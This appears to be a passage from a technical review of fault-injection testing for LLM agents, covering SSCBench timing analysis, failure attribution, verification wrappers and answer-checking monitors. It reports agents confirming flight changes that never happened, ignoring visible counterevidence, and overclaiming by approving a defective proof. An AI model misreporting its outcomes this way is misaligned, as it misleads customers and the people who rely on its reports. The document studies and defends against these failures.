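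The difference between the designs may come partly from their tasks, because MetaGPT wrote code and Table-Critic answered questions. Each system also attempted each task only once per condition, so ordinary variation between runs is counted as harm from the fault. This matters little for MetaGPT with GPT-5, which solved 99% of its tasks on clean runs, but much more for the third system, Camel, which solved at most 37.8%.

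AgentChaos, a fault injector by Gou Tan and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison because four designs attempted the same programming tasks. It alters the responses that an agent receives from its language model, so it simulates an unreliable model service and not an unreliable tool. The table shows how many percentage points each system's success rate fell, averaged over the injected faults:

| System | Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
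|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD | Debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Conversation | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Evolutionary | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

The developers describe the ranking as identical for all four models, but it changes in their own figures. EvoMAC lost the least of any design with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more than both MAD and AutoGen with GPT-5.2. With all four models, the pipeline lost at least twice as much as any other design.

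The most harmful single fault was truncation, which cut the model's response to 30% of its length. Systems generally detected crashes and retried, but a shortened response looked valid and went on to the next step. Later diagnosis correctly identified truncation only 4.3% of the time.

Both studies fit the idea that mistakes travel furthest when nobody can send the work back, but their main results are scores. Jia and colleagues also searched the logs for signs that a system had reacted to the fault, and they interpret a low rate of reactions as a sign that the fault spread silently. That is possible, but a harmless fault would also produce few reactions.

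### A complete path in a running system

Wu's study of 22 incidents in a personal assistant includes a fully documented case of a fault spreading from step to step in real use. An invalid character in text collected from the web cut short a request to a language model, and the software handling the request rejected it with an error code. A logging function then wrote the error message to the channel that the program used for data, so the message ended up in a cache of summaries. A later model call, meant to find common themes in the cache, received a series of error messages and produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models). The assistant sent this analysis to its owner as a routine report.

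The original error was explicit, but it became silent when a program stored its text as if it were data, because the second model then received the text without any sign that a request had failed. This may be why the result differs from the one in *PlanBench-XL*, where agents saw error messages as direct responses to their own calls and never passed them on.

Wu divides the causes of most incidents into a trigger that starts the problem, an amplifier that spreads it, and a concealer that hides it. Here the trigger was the invalid character and the amplifier was the misdirected log message. In fault injection the tester supplies the trigger and uses the trace to find the amplifier and the concealer. The tester could have found this amplifier with almost any fault that made the first request fail.

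Wu and an AI assistant classified the 22 incidents without independent reviewers and judged that four involved invented content of this kind.

### After the fault has gone

Two other incidents resemble the lasting damage in the second round of the OpenStack tests. In one, a monitoring program sent an alert, and the assistant's software saved it in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the owner asked about something unrelated 36 minutes later, the model replied as if to the alert and gave invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings.

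In the other, the agent finished a job and wrote "task complete" in a file that the system treated specially because of its name. While the file contained text, the system prompted the model to answer with a fixed code if nothing needed attention, and then removed that code from outgoing messages. The note therefore blocked the agent's replies to its owner for 13 hours.

Nobody seems to have tested for this kind of damage by running an agent through a second round, as was done for OpenStack, with the fault switched off but the agent's memory kept. Jia and colleagues deleted parts of agents' conversation histories, but only to see how the agents coped within the same task. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* lists memory faults as work in progress for its tracing tool.

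The test itself would be simple. The airline's agent first handles a flight change while the injector suppresses the update and returns a false "success". The tester then switches the injector off and starts a new conversation in which the customer asks for a hotel booking to match the flight. This second task should run from several starting points:

| Agent's memory | Airline's records | A wrong hotel date would point to |
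|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Damage in either place |
| Kept | Restored | A false memory |
| Cleared | Kept | A false record, such as the note in the customer's file |
| Cleared | Restored | Ordinary variation, or damage stored somewhere else |

"Restored" here means that the reservation still shows the flight from before the first conversation and that the false note is gone. The tester should repeat each combination many times and also run it after a first conversation in which the agent had no faulty tool and the customer made no change, because the agent may sometimes book the wrong date even when no fault is injected.

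## Checking whether the agent could have known

A trace may show that the airline's false "success" passed from the tool to the customer and then into the customer's file. This doesn't prove that the agent ignored evidence against it, because there may have been none in its context. *SSCBench*, by He and colleagues, is built around this possibility. An agent that repeats a false tool response has spread the fault, whatever else it had read, but it has ignored evidence only if a contradiction was visible before it used the false information.

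### Four moments in a run

To apply this test, He and colleagues number the steps of a run and locate four moments:

| Symbol | Moment | In the flight change |
|---|---|---|
| T_F | Delivery of the fault | The tool returns "success" |
| T_E | Arrival of counterevidence | A reading of the reservation shows the old flight |
| T_S | First use of the affected fact | The agent first says or does something that depends on whether the flight changed |
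| T_U | First faulty reliance | The agent first treats the change as done |

If counterevidence never appears, T_E = ∞. The other three times always follow the order T_F < T_S ≤ T_U. T_S and T_U differ if the agent's first use is harmless, such as writing "The tool reports success, but I'll check before confirming". A call that only reads the reservation doesn't count as a use, because its argument, the reservation number, is the same whether or not the flight changed.

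Comparing T_E with T_S gives three cases:

- **Before use:** T_E < T_S
- **After use:** T_S < T_E < ∞
- **Never:** T_E = ∞

The comparison uses T_S because every run in which the agent uses the fact has a T_S, even if the agent isn't fooled. T_U exists only in runs where the agent adopts the falsehood. With T_S, the tester can sort all these runs the same way and then see how often the agent adopted the falsehood in each group.

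Here are two invented runs of the suppressed flight change, from the moment the tool responds:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The tool returns "success" | The tool returns "success" |
| 5 | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed | The agent asks for the reservation |
| 6 | The agent asks for the reservation | The reservation shows the old flight |
| 7 | The reservation shows the old flight | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed |

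In Run A, T_F = 4, T_S = T_U = 5 and T_E = 7, so the evidence came after use. In Run B, T_F = 4, T_E = 6 and T_S = T_U = 7, so the evidence came before use. The customer received the same false message in both runs, and the traces contain the same calls, but Run B is the only one in which the agent disregarded evidence it had already been shown. If Run A had stopped at step 5, T_E would be ∞ and the run would belong to the third case.

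### What counts as counterevidence

Information about the reservation doesn't necessarily refute the false "success". He and colleagues set five conditions:

| Condition | Requirement | In the flight change |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative as the false response | The stored reservation qualifies, but the agent's own guess does not |
| Entity | It concerns the same thing | It is this customer's reservation |
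| Scope | It concerns the state or request that the false response describes | The agent read the reservation after the update, with no later change in between |
| Independence | The injector has not altered it to match the falsehood | The tool that reads reservations still returns the real record |
| Sufficiency | Together with what the agent can already see, it contradicts the falsehood | The record shows the old flight |

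The scope condition prevents us from mistaking what the agent read before the update for evidence of whether the update worked. The agent has usually read the reservation before changing it, so the old flight is already in its context.

The agent may need several pieces of information before it has sufficient evidence of a fault. In the shop, one fault gave an item in a customer's order the wrong option. The product record lists the valid variants, but the agent can use it to identify the error only after seeing which variant the order contains. T_E is then the step at which the agent receives the last piece it needs. A difference between the price in an order and the current catalogue price would not be sufficient evidence, because the two prices need not match.

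Facts that a model remembers from training don't count either, because *SSCBench* defines counterevidence as something that reaches the agent through the task. Yang and colleagues did rely on remembered facts, corrupting search results for questions the models could answer unaided. All 14 of their models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several answered "Albert II" after reading a false search result. Those models had reason to doubt the tool, but they had not disregarded counterevidence as *SSCBench* defines it.

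### Making sure that the agent could have looked

It is unfair to blame an agent for missing evidence that it could never have found with its tools. He and colleagues therefore accepted a test case only after recording at least one way for the agent to reach the counterevidence before it used the false information. The route had to use the agent's ordinary tools and permissions, and only arguments that the agent could obtain itself. All 120 cases met this condition.

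Real software doesn't always make this check so easy. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested commands that normally ask the user a question before they act. The program that runs an agent's commands often closes their input, so the question goes unanswered. When this happened, 18 of 156 commands returned the success code without doing what they had been asked, including a delete command that left the files in place. These are suppressed writes that occurred without fault injection. An agent could discover the failed deletion by listing the files, but the success code gives it no reason to.

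### How often the evidence arrived in time

The experiment used two simulated services, a shop and an airline, with 30 cases for each of the four fault types. He and colleagues tested five models, three of them with three repetitions and two with one, for a total of 1,191 faulted runs. Their main analysis takes only the first repetition. This table covers the 531 of those runs in which the agent used the affected fact:

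| Fault | Runs | Evidence before use | After use | Never | Adopted the falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return date moved earlier | 149 | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Wrong payment category | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| Wrong item option | 91 | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| Suppressed update | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

(The adoption count for item options leaves out control cases.)

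For the first two faults, the agent always had the evidence in time because the false response contained it. The false return date was earlier than the outward flight's date, which was still correct, but every agent accepted the trip. This is the study's clearest case of agents disregarding visible evidence, although "visible" means only that the text was in the agent's context. To notice the error, the agent had to compare two dates that it may have had no other reason to compare.

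With the suppressed update, the agent had to make another call to find evidence that the update had failed. It adopted the false "success" in 101 runs. In 17 of these it had counterevidence before it used the result, in 27 it had counterevidence only afterwards, and in 57 it never had any. A tester who reported that agents "believed the false acknowledgement despite contrary evidence" in 101 of 141 runs would be wrong about 84 of those 101.

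Agents adopted the falsehood in all 84 runs without timely evidence. This is unsurprising, because an agent that reports on the update before reading the reservation has only the acknowledgement to rely on, and according to the tool's documentation, "success" meant the change had been saved. When the evidence arrived in time, agents adopted the falsehood in 17 of 57 runs (30%).

### Models that looked and models that did not

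The five models differed enormously in how often they read the reservation again. (These counts follow from the paper's percentages.)

| Model | Runs | Evidence before use | After use | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

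GPT-5.6 Luna saw the old flight in time in every run and adopted the false "success" in only one (3%). DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw it and adopted the falsehood in every run (100%). The experiment therefore gives no information about how well DeepSeek-V4-Pro weighs conflicting evidence, because the model never had any. GPT-5.6 Terra also adopted the falsehood in every run, but in 20 of its 25 runs it read the reservation just too late.

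DeepSeek Flash received the evidence in time in 25 runs, and the published counts imply that it accepted the false claim in at least 13 of them. The pooled 30% therefore averages one model that nearly always followed the record and another that failed to do so about half the time.

These differences are not fixed traits of the models. The interface had included a cue to read the reservation back, and He and colleagues removed it in 115 matched pairs of runs with four of the models:

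| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the reservation back | 61 | 18 |
| Evidence arrived before use | 54 | 0 |
| Agent adopted the falsehood | 76 | 115 |

GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the four, so it lost its perfect record of timely checks without the cue. A small difference in the interface can thus make a model that seemed careful look gullible. Testers should use the same prompts and tool descriptions as the live system, since a hint in the test environment would hide the weakness they are looking for.

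Some variation remained even without any such change. Of the 89 combinations of model and case with several usable runs, 11 fell into different evidence cases on different repetitions. The tester therefore has to determine the timing from each run's trace and can't assign it in advance from the type of fault.

In another paired test, He and colleagues made the reservation record agree with the false "success" for the two DeepSeek models, so reading the record could no longer expose the fault. The models adopted the falsehood in all 56 pairs, up from 47. In the nine runs where they had not adopted it before, they evidently relied on the contradiction in the record, not on a general suspicion of the tool.

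### After the first mistake

Agents that found the old flight after telling the customer the booking had been changed nearly always withdrew the claim. But in 14 of the 17 runs where the agent had already seen the old flight when it made the claim, it still endorsed the false "success" at the end. This makes sense if agents reconsider mainly when they see something new, because these agents had already passed over the evidence once.

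*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes how that can happen. The researchers gave a model a mathematical proof with one defective step and asked it to sign off on the proof. Some reports that approved the proof restated the defective step in its correct form without mentioning the change. The model seems to have described the argument it expected instead of the one in the file. An agent that expects a changed reservation might misread the record in the same way, though nobody has shown that this explains the 17 runs.

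Agents did not always correct themselves after late evidence either. With the wrong item option, 32 agents adopted the falsehood before they received counterevidence, and 20 of them still endorsed it at the end.

### Finding the first faulty reliance automatically

Reading every trace by hand takes a long time, so testers will want a program to find T_U. However, an error of one step can matter. If the program placed the first faulty reliance in Run B at step 6 instead of step 7, it would fall at the same step as the evidence, and the agent would appear to have had no warning.

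Three human reviewers labelled 120 faulted runs independently, and wherever all three located a first faulty reliance, they chose the same step in 84 of 86 runs. Automatic methods did much worse on the 88 runs with a known answer. F1 in this table combines the share of reported adoptions that were real with the share of real adoptions found, and 1 is a perfect score:

| Method | Adoption (F1) | Exact step of first faulty reliance |
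|---|---|---|
| LLM judge with the trace, tool descriptions and policy | 0.64 | 34% |
| The same judge with a description of the fault | 0.82 | 49% |
| AgentRx, a published tool for diagnosing failed runs, adapted to these faults | 0.82 | 51% |
| Rules learned from correct databases | 0.77 | 0% |

The learned rules often raised an alarm one step away from the right step but never at it, probably because they react to the wrong value itself, which the agent uses only later.

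The other methods also tended to detect the fault itself instead of the agent's reliance on it. On faulted runs where the agent had not adopted the falsehood, the better-informed judge wrongly reported adoption in 16 of 20 verdicts and AgentRx in 16 of 30.

AgentRx found about 90% of adoptions when counterevidence appeared somewhere in the run, but only 9% when it never did. It therefore missed nearly all the runs in which the agent simply trusted the acknowledgement. *CatchBench* (2026) makes the general point that an auditor can catch a failure only with the evidence in the record, so a poor score may reflect a thin record as much as a weak method. In these runs, the agent's trace looks like a successful booking. The injector's log contains the missing evidence, and the tester should match it against the trace before asking any model for a verdict.

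Newer or larger models don't remove the difficulty. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to find the first decisive mistake in failed runs. Five recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, chose the right step in 43% to 52% of short traces, which averaged nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of longer traces, which averaged 29. That task is harder in one respect, because the model isn't told what went wrong. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a more structured analysis raised step accuracy from 2–4% to 28–31% on another set of failures, but that is still far too low for sorting runs by the order of two events.

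A program written for the particular fault can do better. He and his colleagues used one that searched for later references to the affected fact and classified each by the fault's written definition. In 79 runs, both the program and the reviewers found a step where the agent first wrongly relied on the fact, and they identified the same step in 75 of them. The same team wrote the definitions and the program, so another group might not get such close agreement, but the result suggests that testers should build the search around the fault they injected.

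### Is failing to look the real weakness?

One reply to the objection is that it excuses the agent too easily. The agent could have read the reservation in all 141 runs. The customer has the wrong flight either way, and an agent that makes bookings ought to confirm them.

There is good evidence that, in at least some settings, most failures happen because agents don't check the records available to them. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line notes from earlier work and let them open the source records for two. One note warned against a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the warning. When the agents chose which records to open, they followed the current record in only 34 of 150 decisions. When the experimenter replaced one of their two choices with the relevant record, they followed it in 145. This comparison shows the effect of checking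 more directly than *SSCBench* does, because the experimenter assigned the check, whereas the agents in *SSCBench* chose whether to look.

But the experimenter knew which record mattered. An airline's agent doesn't know which acknowledgement is false, so it would have to check all of them, and each check takes another call. In Nakayashiki's test, agents allowed to open four records instead of two chose the relevant one 88.7% of the time. Whether skipping a check is a fault in the agent therefore depends partly on how many calls it can make and how much harm a mistake would do. It is reasonable to expect an agent to make one extra call for a flight booking, but it may not be for a minor note in a file.

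Seeing the evidence isn't always enough, either. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) changed tools without warning after an agent had learned to use them. For example, they renamed a calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". The calendar still accepted the old name, but saved the event with nobody invited. Of the 97 runs that made such an outdated call and then read the stored result, 94 recovered. In one set of tests, though, three of the six models never read it. In another condition, the service returned the stored result after every write, whether or not the agent asked. Of the 77 runs that still failed, 59 had received a result showing the error and made no further attempt to correct it. Agents that look for evidence may be the ones already inclined to use it.

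Failing to read enough of the evidence and failing after reading a relevant passage seem to be largely separate weaknesses. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) examined 3,807 wrong answers from agents that searched for documents before answering. About half showed only the first weakness, about a fifth showed only the second, and 11% to 13% showed both.

In *EpiSEM-Bench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that models can fail to look for missing facts or fail to act on them once found. They removed facts from tool responses, such as the limit on what an employee may approve, and provided a separate tool that would restore them. When the requested action was forbidden, GLM-4.7-Flash asked for the missing facts in only 1.7% of tests. MiMo-V2.5-Pro asked far more often, but in some of those runs it still took the action after reading that it was forbidden. A prompt to check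 for missing facts would help GLM-4.7-Flash more than MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but a single failure rate would not distinguish their problems.

The reply is therefore right that failing to look can be a weakness, but it is a different claim from disregarding evidence and needs a different count. For the suppressed update, the counts are:

| Claim | Runs | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| The false "success" propagated | 101 | All 141 runs |
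| The agent relied on it without first verifying it | 84 | All 141 runs |
| The agent disregarded visible evidence | 17 | The 57 runs with evidence before use |

The last row needs its own denominator, counting only cases where the agent saw the information, because an agent can't disregard what it hasn't seen. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no such cases, so its entry should be "not observed" rather than 0% or 100%.

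### A reporting checklist

A report on a fault-injection test should state:

1. What would refute each injected falsehood, and how the agent could have reached it before use.
2. How many runs had counterevidence before use, after use and never, for each model, with undecidable runs listed separately.
3. The number of adoptions in each group, and the denominator for every claim about propagation, verification or disregard of evidence.
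4. Any wording in the prompts or tools that encourages the agent to check its work.
5. Whether the agent later withdrew the false claim and, as a separate result, whether it repaired the damage.
6. How often automatic labels matched human ones, both for adoption and for the exact step, in each of the three evidence groups.

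## Acting on the results: adding checks and testing again

In most of the runs where agents were fooled by He and colleagues' suppressed booking update, they confirmed the change without having seen the old flight in the reservation, so the reservation needs to be read sooner. In the rest, they had seen the old flight and confirmed the change anyway, so reading the reservation again would probably not have helped. Software around the agent can handle both cases by reading the reservation and blocking the confirmation if the reservation is wrong.

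### Three places for a check

After their tests on OpenStack, Cotroneo and colleagues recommended that the platform verify a resource at the end of each API call and return an error if its state is wrong. An operator who learns of a failure immediately may only have to undo the changes from one call, whereas some of the undetected failures required restoring a whole database. The team also advised checking resources that a call affects indirectly, such as confirming that a machine still works after a user attaches a volume to it.

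The group then tried this out. Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Runtime Verification via Event Stream Processing in Cloud Computing Infrastructures*, proposed a lightweight monitor for OpenStack. *Run-time Failure Detection via Non-intrusive Event Analysis* (2023) derived monitoring rules from fault-free runs and tested them with injected faults. Together with OpenStack's own failure logs, the rules reached an F1 score above 90% and an accuracy of 85%. Rules learned from normal sequences of events would suit an agent less well, because its clean runs differ so much, but checks on the records carry over easily:

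| When | Check | For the airline's agent |
|---|---|---|
| After a write | Read the record back | The reservation shows Thursday's flight |
| After a read | Compare the response with known limits and totals | The fee is not negative, and the list has as many flights as the timetable |
| Before an irreversible action | Stop if an earlier check failed or was inconclusive | No confirmation email goes out until the reservation is right |

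The checks after a read are the weakest. A limit catches a fee of −$80 but not an incorrect fee of $112, and a count catches a partial list only if the expected total comes from another source. For other silent faults, Mazumder and Lia suggest checking timestamps to catch stale data, comparing calls to catch contradictions, and testing relevance to catch answers to the wrong question.

### A check for the flight change

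The following pseudocode replaces the agent's direct call to the update tool:

```
change_flight(request):
    before = read the reservation
    key    = a new identifier for this request
    repeat at most twice:
        response = call the update tool with request and key
        if response is a definite refusal: return "not changed"
        state = verify(request, before)
        if state is TRUE:    return "changed"
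        if state is UNKNOWN: return "not confirmed"
    return "not changed"
```

verify(request, before):
    read the reservation until it matches the request
        or the time limit passes
    if flight, date, cabin and payment all match: return TRUE
    if the reservation is the same as before:     return FALSE
    otherwise, or if no reading succeeded:        return UNKNOWN
```

The software allows the confirmation email and the note in the customer's file only if the result is "changed". If the result is "not changed", the agent tells the customer that they are still booked on the old flight. If it is "not confirmed", a person takes over. When the tool loses the update once, the second attempt makes the change. When the tool loses it every time, the run ends in a reported failure.

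The three possible results come from *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026). The wrapper in that paper checks whether an action took effect before repeating it, but only after an ambiguous response, such as a timeout. It accepts an explicit "success" without checking, so it would miss the suppressed flight change. The version above also checks after a "success".

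Comparing every field matters because a partly completed update can leave a record that exists but is wrong. The time limit matters because some databases take a while to show a new value to every reader. If the program checked too early, saw the old flight and sent the update again, it might charge the customer twice. A tester can base the limit on the longest delay in clean runs. The 35-second time window in the 2023 OpenStack monitor was set this way.

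The request's key also protects against double charging. If the service supports such keys, it carries out repeated requests with the same key only once. After a false "success", however, a service that has already marked the request as done may return the same acknowledgement without carrying out the retry. Reading the reservation a second time would reveal this.

### What the check costs and misses

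Checking a successful change takes at least one extra read, or two if the agent had not already looked at the reservation. Ordinary code makes the comparison, so the model doesn't have to run again. Engineering the checks probably takes more effort than running them, because somebody has to define a correct result for each tool. As Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out, software can't infer this from the call alone.

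The check also fails if it reads from the same corrupted source as the acknowledgement. A faulty cache might show Thursday's flight while the airline's main database still has the old one. When He and colleagues made the record agree with the falsehood, agents that read the record were fooled in the same way. The check should therefore read from the system that will decide whether the customer can board.

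It also cannot catch a mistake in the agent's request. If the agent asks for Friday when the customer wanted Thursday, the reservation will match the request. Gurram suggests comparing the arguments of each call with what the user asked for. In an offline trial, this comparison separated faulty runs from clean ones, but Gurram gives the result little weight because the test partly guaranteed it.

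### How much verification has helped

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, tested agents with tools that reported success although the requested change had not happened, or failure although it had. Each pair of runs had the same task, model and fault, but the agent could obtain reliable evidence of the final state in only one of them. Across 144 pairs, access to that evidence reduced the rate of false claims about the outcome by 27.8 percentage points.

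The reduction varied widely between models. It was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose reports were already cautious enough to avoid these errors. In a smaller test of 27 pairs, where a tool had completed only part of a task but overstated its success, verification improved the accuracy of the final claim by 51.9 points. Wang deliberately triggered these faults, so the figures don't measure how many errors a check would prevent in normal service.

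Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues measured a different benefit, fewer duplicate actions after ambiguous errors. Their agent, built on Gemini Flash-Lite, set up customer accounts and recorded invoices. At the highest fault level, duplicates occurred in 72% and 76% of runs on the two tasks without the wrapper, and in 20% on both with it. The comparison overstates the wrapper's benefit, because the agent without it was instructed to retry failed calls without checking.

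In a separate trial, they compared the full wrapper with one that checked but never retried:

| | Task success | Duplicate actions |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 72% | 28% |

The gap between the last two rows may well be due to chance, but most of the benefit evidently came from checking. If a duplicate would be harmful and the service has no keys, reporting the failure may be safer than retrying.

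### Asking the agent to check

An instruction in the prompt would be much easier to add than a program. Kraishan tried telling the agent to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was as expected, using Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its thinking mode. Detection rose by 2.5 percentage points with thinking and 0.6 without, and both differences were well within what chance could produce. For silent faults alone, detection fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

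This result comes from testing one sentence on one family of models, and other wordings might work better. Sun and colleagues did improve detection with a short warning, but their models were asked to judge a single output, whereas Kraishan's agents had a longer task to finish.

Kaynar and colleagues tested a different instruction, to report missing data and never invent a value. Confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% of faulted runs, with almost no loss of correct answers. The improvement came mainly from loud faults. After permission errors the rate fell from 15% to 6%, but after partial results it went from 38% to 40%. An agent that treats a partial table as complete has no cue to apply the instruction. A more specific prompt may do better, since a cue to read the reservation back changed agents' behavior in He and colleagues' tests.

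Removing an agent's step-by-step reasoning to save money is likely to make confident wrong answers more common. When Kaynar and colleagues did this, such answers increased with every type of fault. After partial results, for example, they rose from 38% to 52%. Correct answers stayed at about 46% of all faulted runs, so a tester who tracked only the success rate would have missed the increase.

### A monitor that checks the answer

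Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor with two parts. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the run after every step once an error has appeared, and can send the agent advice up to five times. For example, it might suggest retrying after a timeout but looking for another source after a refusal. The second part examines the final answer in four stages:

| Stage | Done by | What it does |
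|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Code | Rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool response |
| Surface | Code | Asks the agent to restate an answer that contains no checkable value |
| Recompute | Code | Recalculates sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent retrieved, and rejects a mismatch |
| Drift | Language model | Rejects an answer to a materially different question |

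The recalculation has to happen before the grounding stage can reject anything, because a correct total often doesn't appear in any tool response. A single real value is enough to pass the grounding stage, even if the other values are invented.

In an early version, a language model judged whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The later version moved most of the checking into code and let the agent revise a rejected answer once, so a false rejection would not necessarily ruin the run. It still rejected some correct answers, for instance when it misread which total a task required.

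The monitor improved the results overall:

| Outcome of faulted runs | No monitor | Full monitor | Code-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 33.0% | 31.9% |
| Confident wrong answer | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |

The code-only version left out the drift stage. The paper describes no other change, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 presumably still advised the agents during the run. This makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from checking answers and how much from a stronger model helping weaker ones. Correct answers rose most for the two Llama agents, from 19% to 39% and from 33% to 55%. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of confident wrong answers fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell, by 5.7 points.

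The supervision accounts for most of the extra model calls, averaging 6.4 per run for agents that took about 11 steps. The final check adds at most one more.

The monitor helped least with silent ingestion, where the agent accepts partial data uncritically. The rate of confident wrong answers after partial results fell only from 38.3% to 32.1% with the full monitor, and it was 40.7% with the code-only version, no better than with no monitor. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted because no error had appeared to trigger it. The recalculation can't help either, because if the tool returns half of a revenue table, the recalculated sum of that half matches the agent's answer. Catching this fault requires checking the data against a row count from another source when they arrive.

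### Comparing a monitor with random refusals

Any monitor that makes an agent refuse to answer will reduce the number of wrong answers, even if it picks the refusals at random. Gurram therefore compared a monitor against random refusal at the same rate. The monitor withheld the answer after a second tool error, or if the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool response. It used no language model and took about seven microseconds per run.

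Scored by substring match, the monitor cut GPT-4o-mini's wrong answers from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks. Refusing at random would have cut them to 37.1%, so only about four of the 23 points came from choosing the right answers to withhold. The monitor did worse when scored by the validator. It withheld answers on 186 tasks, and the agent had got 100 of those wrong in a separate run without the monitor, compared with about 130 expected from refusing at random. Differences between the two runs may explain part of this shortfall, but there is no sign that the monitor distinguished good answers from bad.

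One reason was its rule about numbers, which reacted to list numbering and parts of dates. The monitor also failed to detect the wrong arguments that Gurram injected. Its error rule fired on 3.2% of runs with that fault and 3.5% of the same tasks without it, because a call with a valid but wrong argument runs normally.

The monitor by Kaynar and colleagues increased correct answers and reduced both honest failures and confident wrong answers, which refusing at random could not achieve.

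### Replaying the same fault

A tester who adds a check and then runs a new set of random faults can't tell whether the check helped or the faults were easier. *AgentCheck*, the tool by Mazumder and Lia, avoids this by repeating the same fault:

1. Run the agent with its real tools and save every response.
2. Run it again with the saved responses, but change one of them. If the agent makes a call that isn't in the record, send that call to the real tool.
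3. Apply the pass/fail checks written for that fault.
4. Add a repair and run the agent a third time, with the same change at the same call.
5. Confirm the repair if every check that failed in step 3 now passes.

Because some calls reach real tools, Mazumder and Lia advise using servers that are read-only or isolated from live systems.

Five agents were tested on 120 scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 105, two agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 96 each, GPT-4.1 mini passed 89 and Llama 3.3 70B passed 77. All five did worst on the 40 scenarios with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data, where DeepSeek passed 29 and Llama 13.

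Mazumder and Lia then added repairs to the Llama agent. The scores are out of ten:

| Fault | No repair | Automatic retry | All repairs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| Server error | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| Permission denied | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Stale data | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Contradictory data | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Answer to a different question | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Empty result | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Small differences between these scores mean little. The same Llama agent without repairs scored five on server errors in this test but eight in the earlier comparison of agents. A filter for hidden instructions also appeared to raise the score from five to ten, although it has no obvious connection to server errors.

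The retry worked on timeouts because the timeout message triggered it and the second call returned the real response. Stale data produces no error message, so the program never retried. Retrying every call wouldn't help in real use either, because a permanently wrong value would come back each time. Cotroneo and colleagues make the same distinction for software bugs. A retry can get past a bug that depends on temporary timing conditions, but not one that the same input always triggers.

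The perfect score on permission errors is misleading for a related reason. *AgentCheck* alters only one call, so the refusal disappears when the program tries again. A real refusal usually lasts until somebody grants access, as it did in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues. A fault used to test a repair must therefore last as long as the real one would.

### Keeping back faults and clean runs

Mazumder and Lia warn that a confirmed repair covers one fault in one scenario. If a developer adjusts a check until it catches a particular fault, the check may catch only that fault. Panthi and Abdelfattah's detector, for example, did much worse on new silent faults than on those in an existing benchmark. The tester should therefore withhold some fault types and tasks from whoever writes the repair, and test with them only once the repair is finished.

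Clean runs are needed because *AgentCheck* looks only at the checks that failed before. An agent that refused to confirm any booking would pass a test for false confirmations. Even a low rate of false alarms can be a serious problem when faults are rare. Suppose 1% of flight changes fail silently and a check catches 80% of the failures but wrongly blocks 5% of the successful changes. In 10,000 changes, it would catch 80 failures and block 495 successful changes.

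For the flight change, the final test could include these cases:

| Case | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| The update works normally | Confirm it, without sending a second update |
| The tool loses the update once | Repeat it, then confirm |
| The tool loses every update | Tell the customer that the flight has not changed |
| The update works, but the new flight appears in the record ten seconds later | Wait, then confirm, without sending a second update |
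| The update works, but the tool returns a timeout | Confirm it, without sending a second update |
| The flight changes, but the payment method is wrong | Pass the case to a person |
| The reservation tool also shows the new flight falsely | Look at an independent source |

The pseudocode would fail the last case because it reads only one source. The airline could add a second source or accept the risk, but it should record the failure either way.
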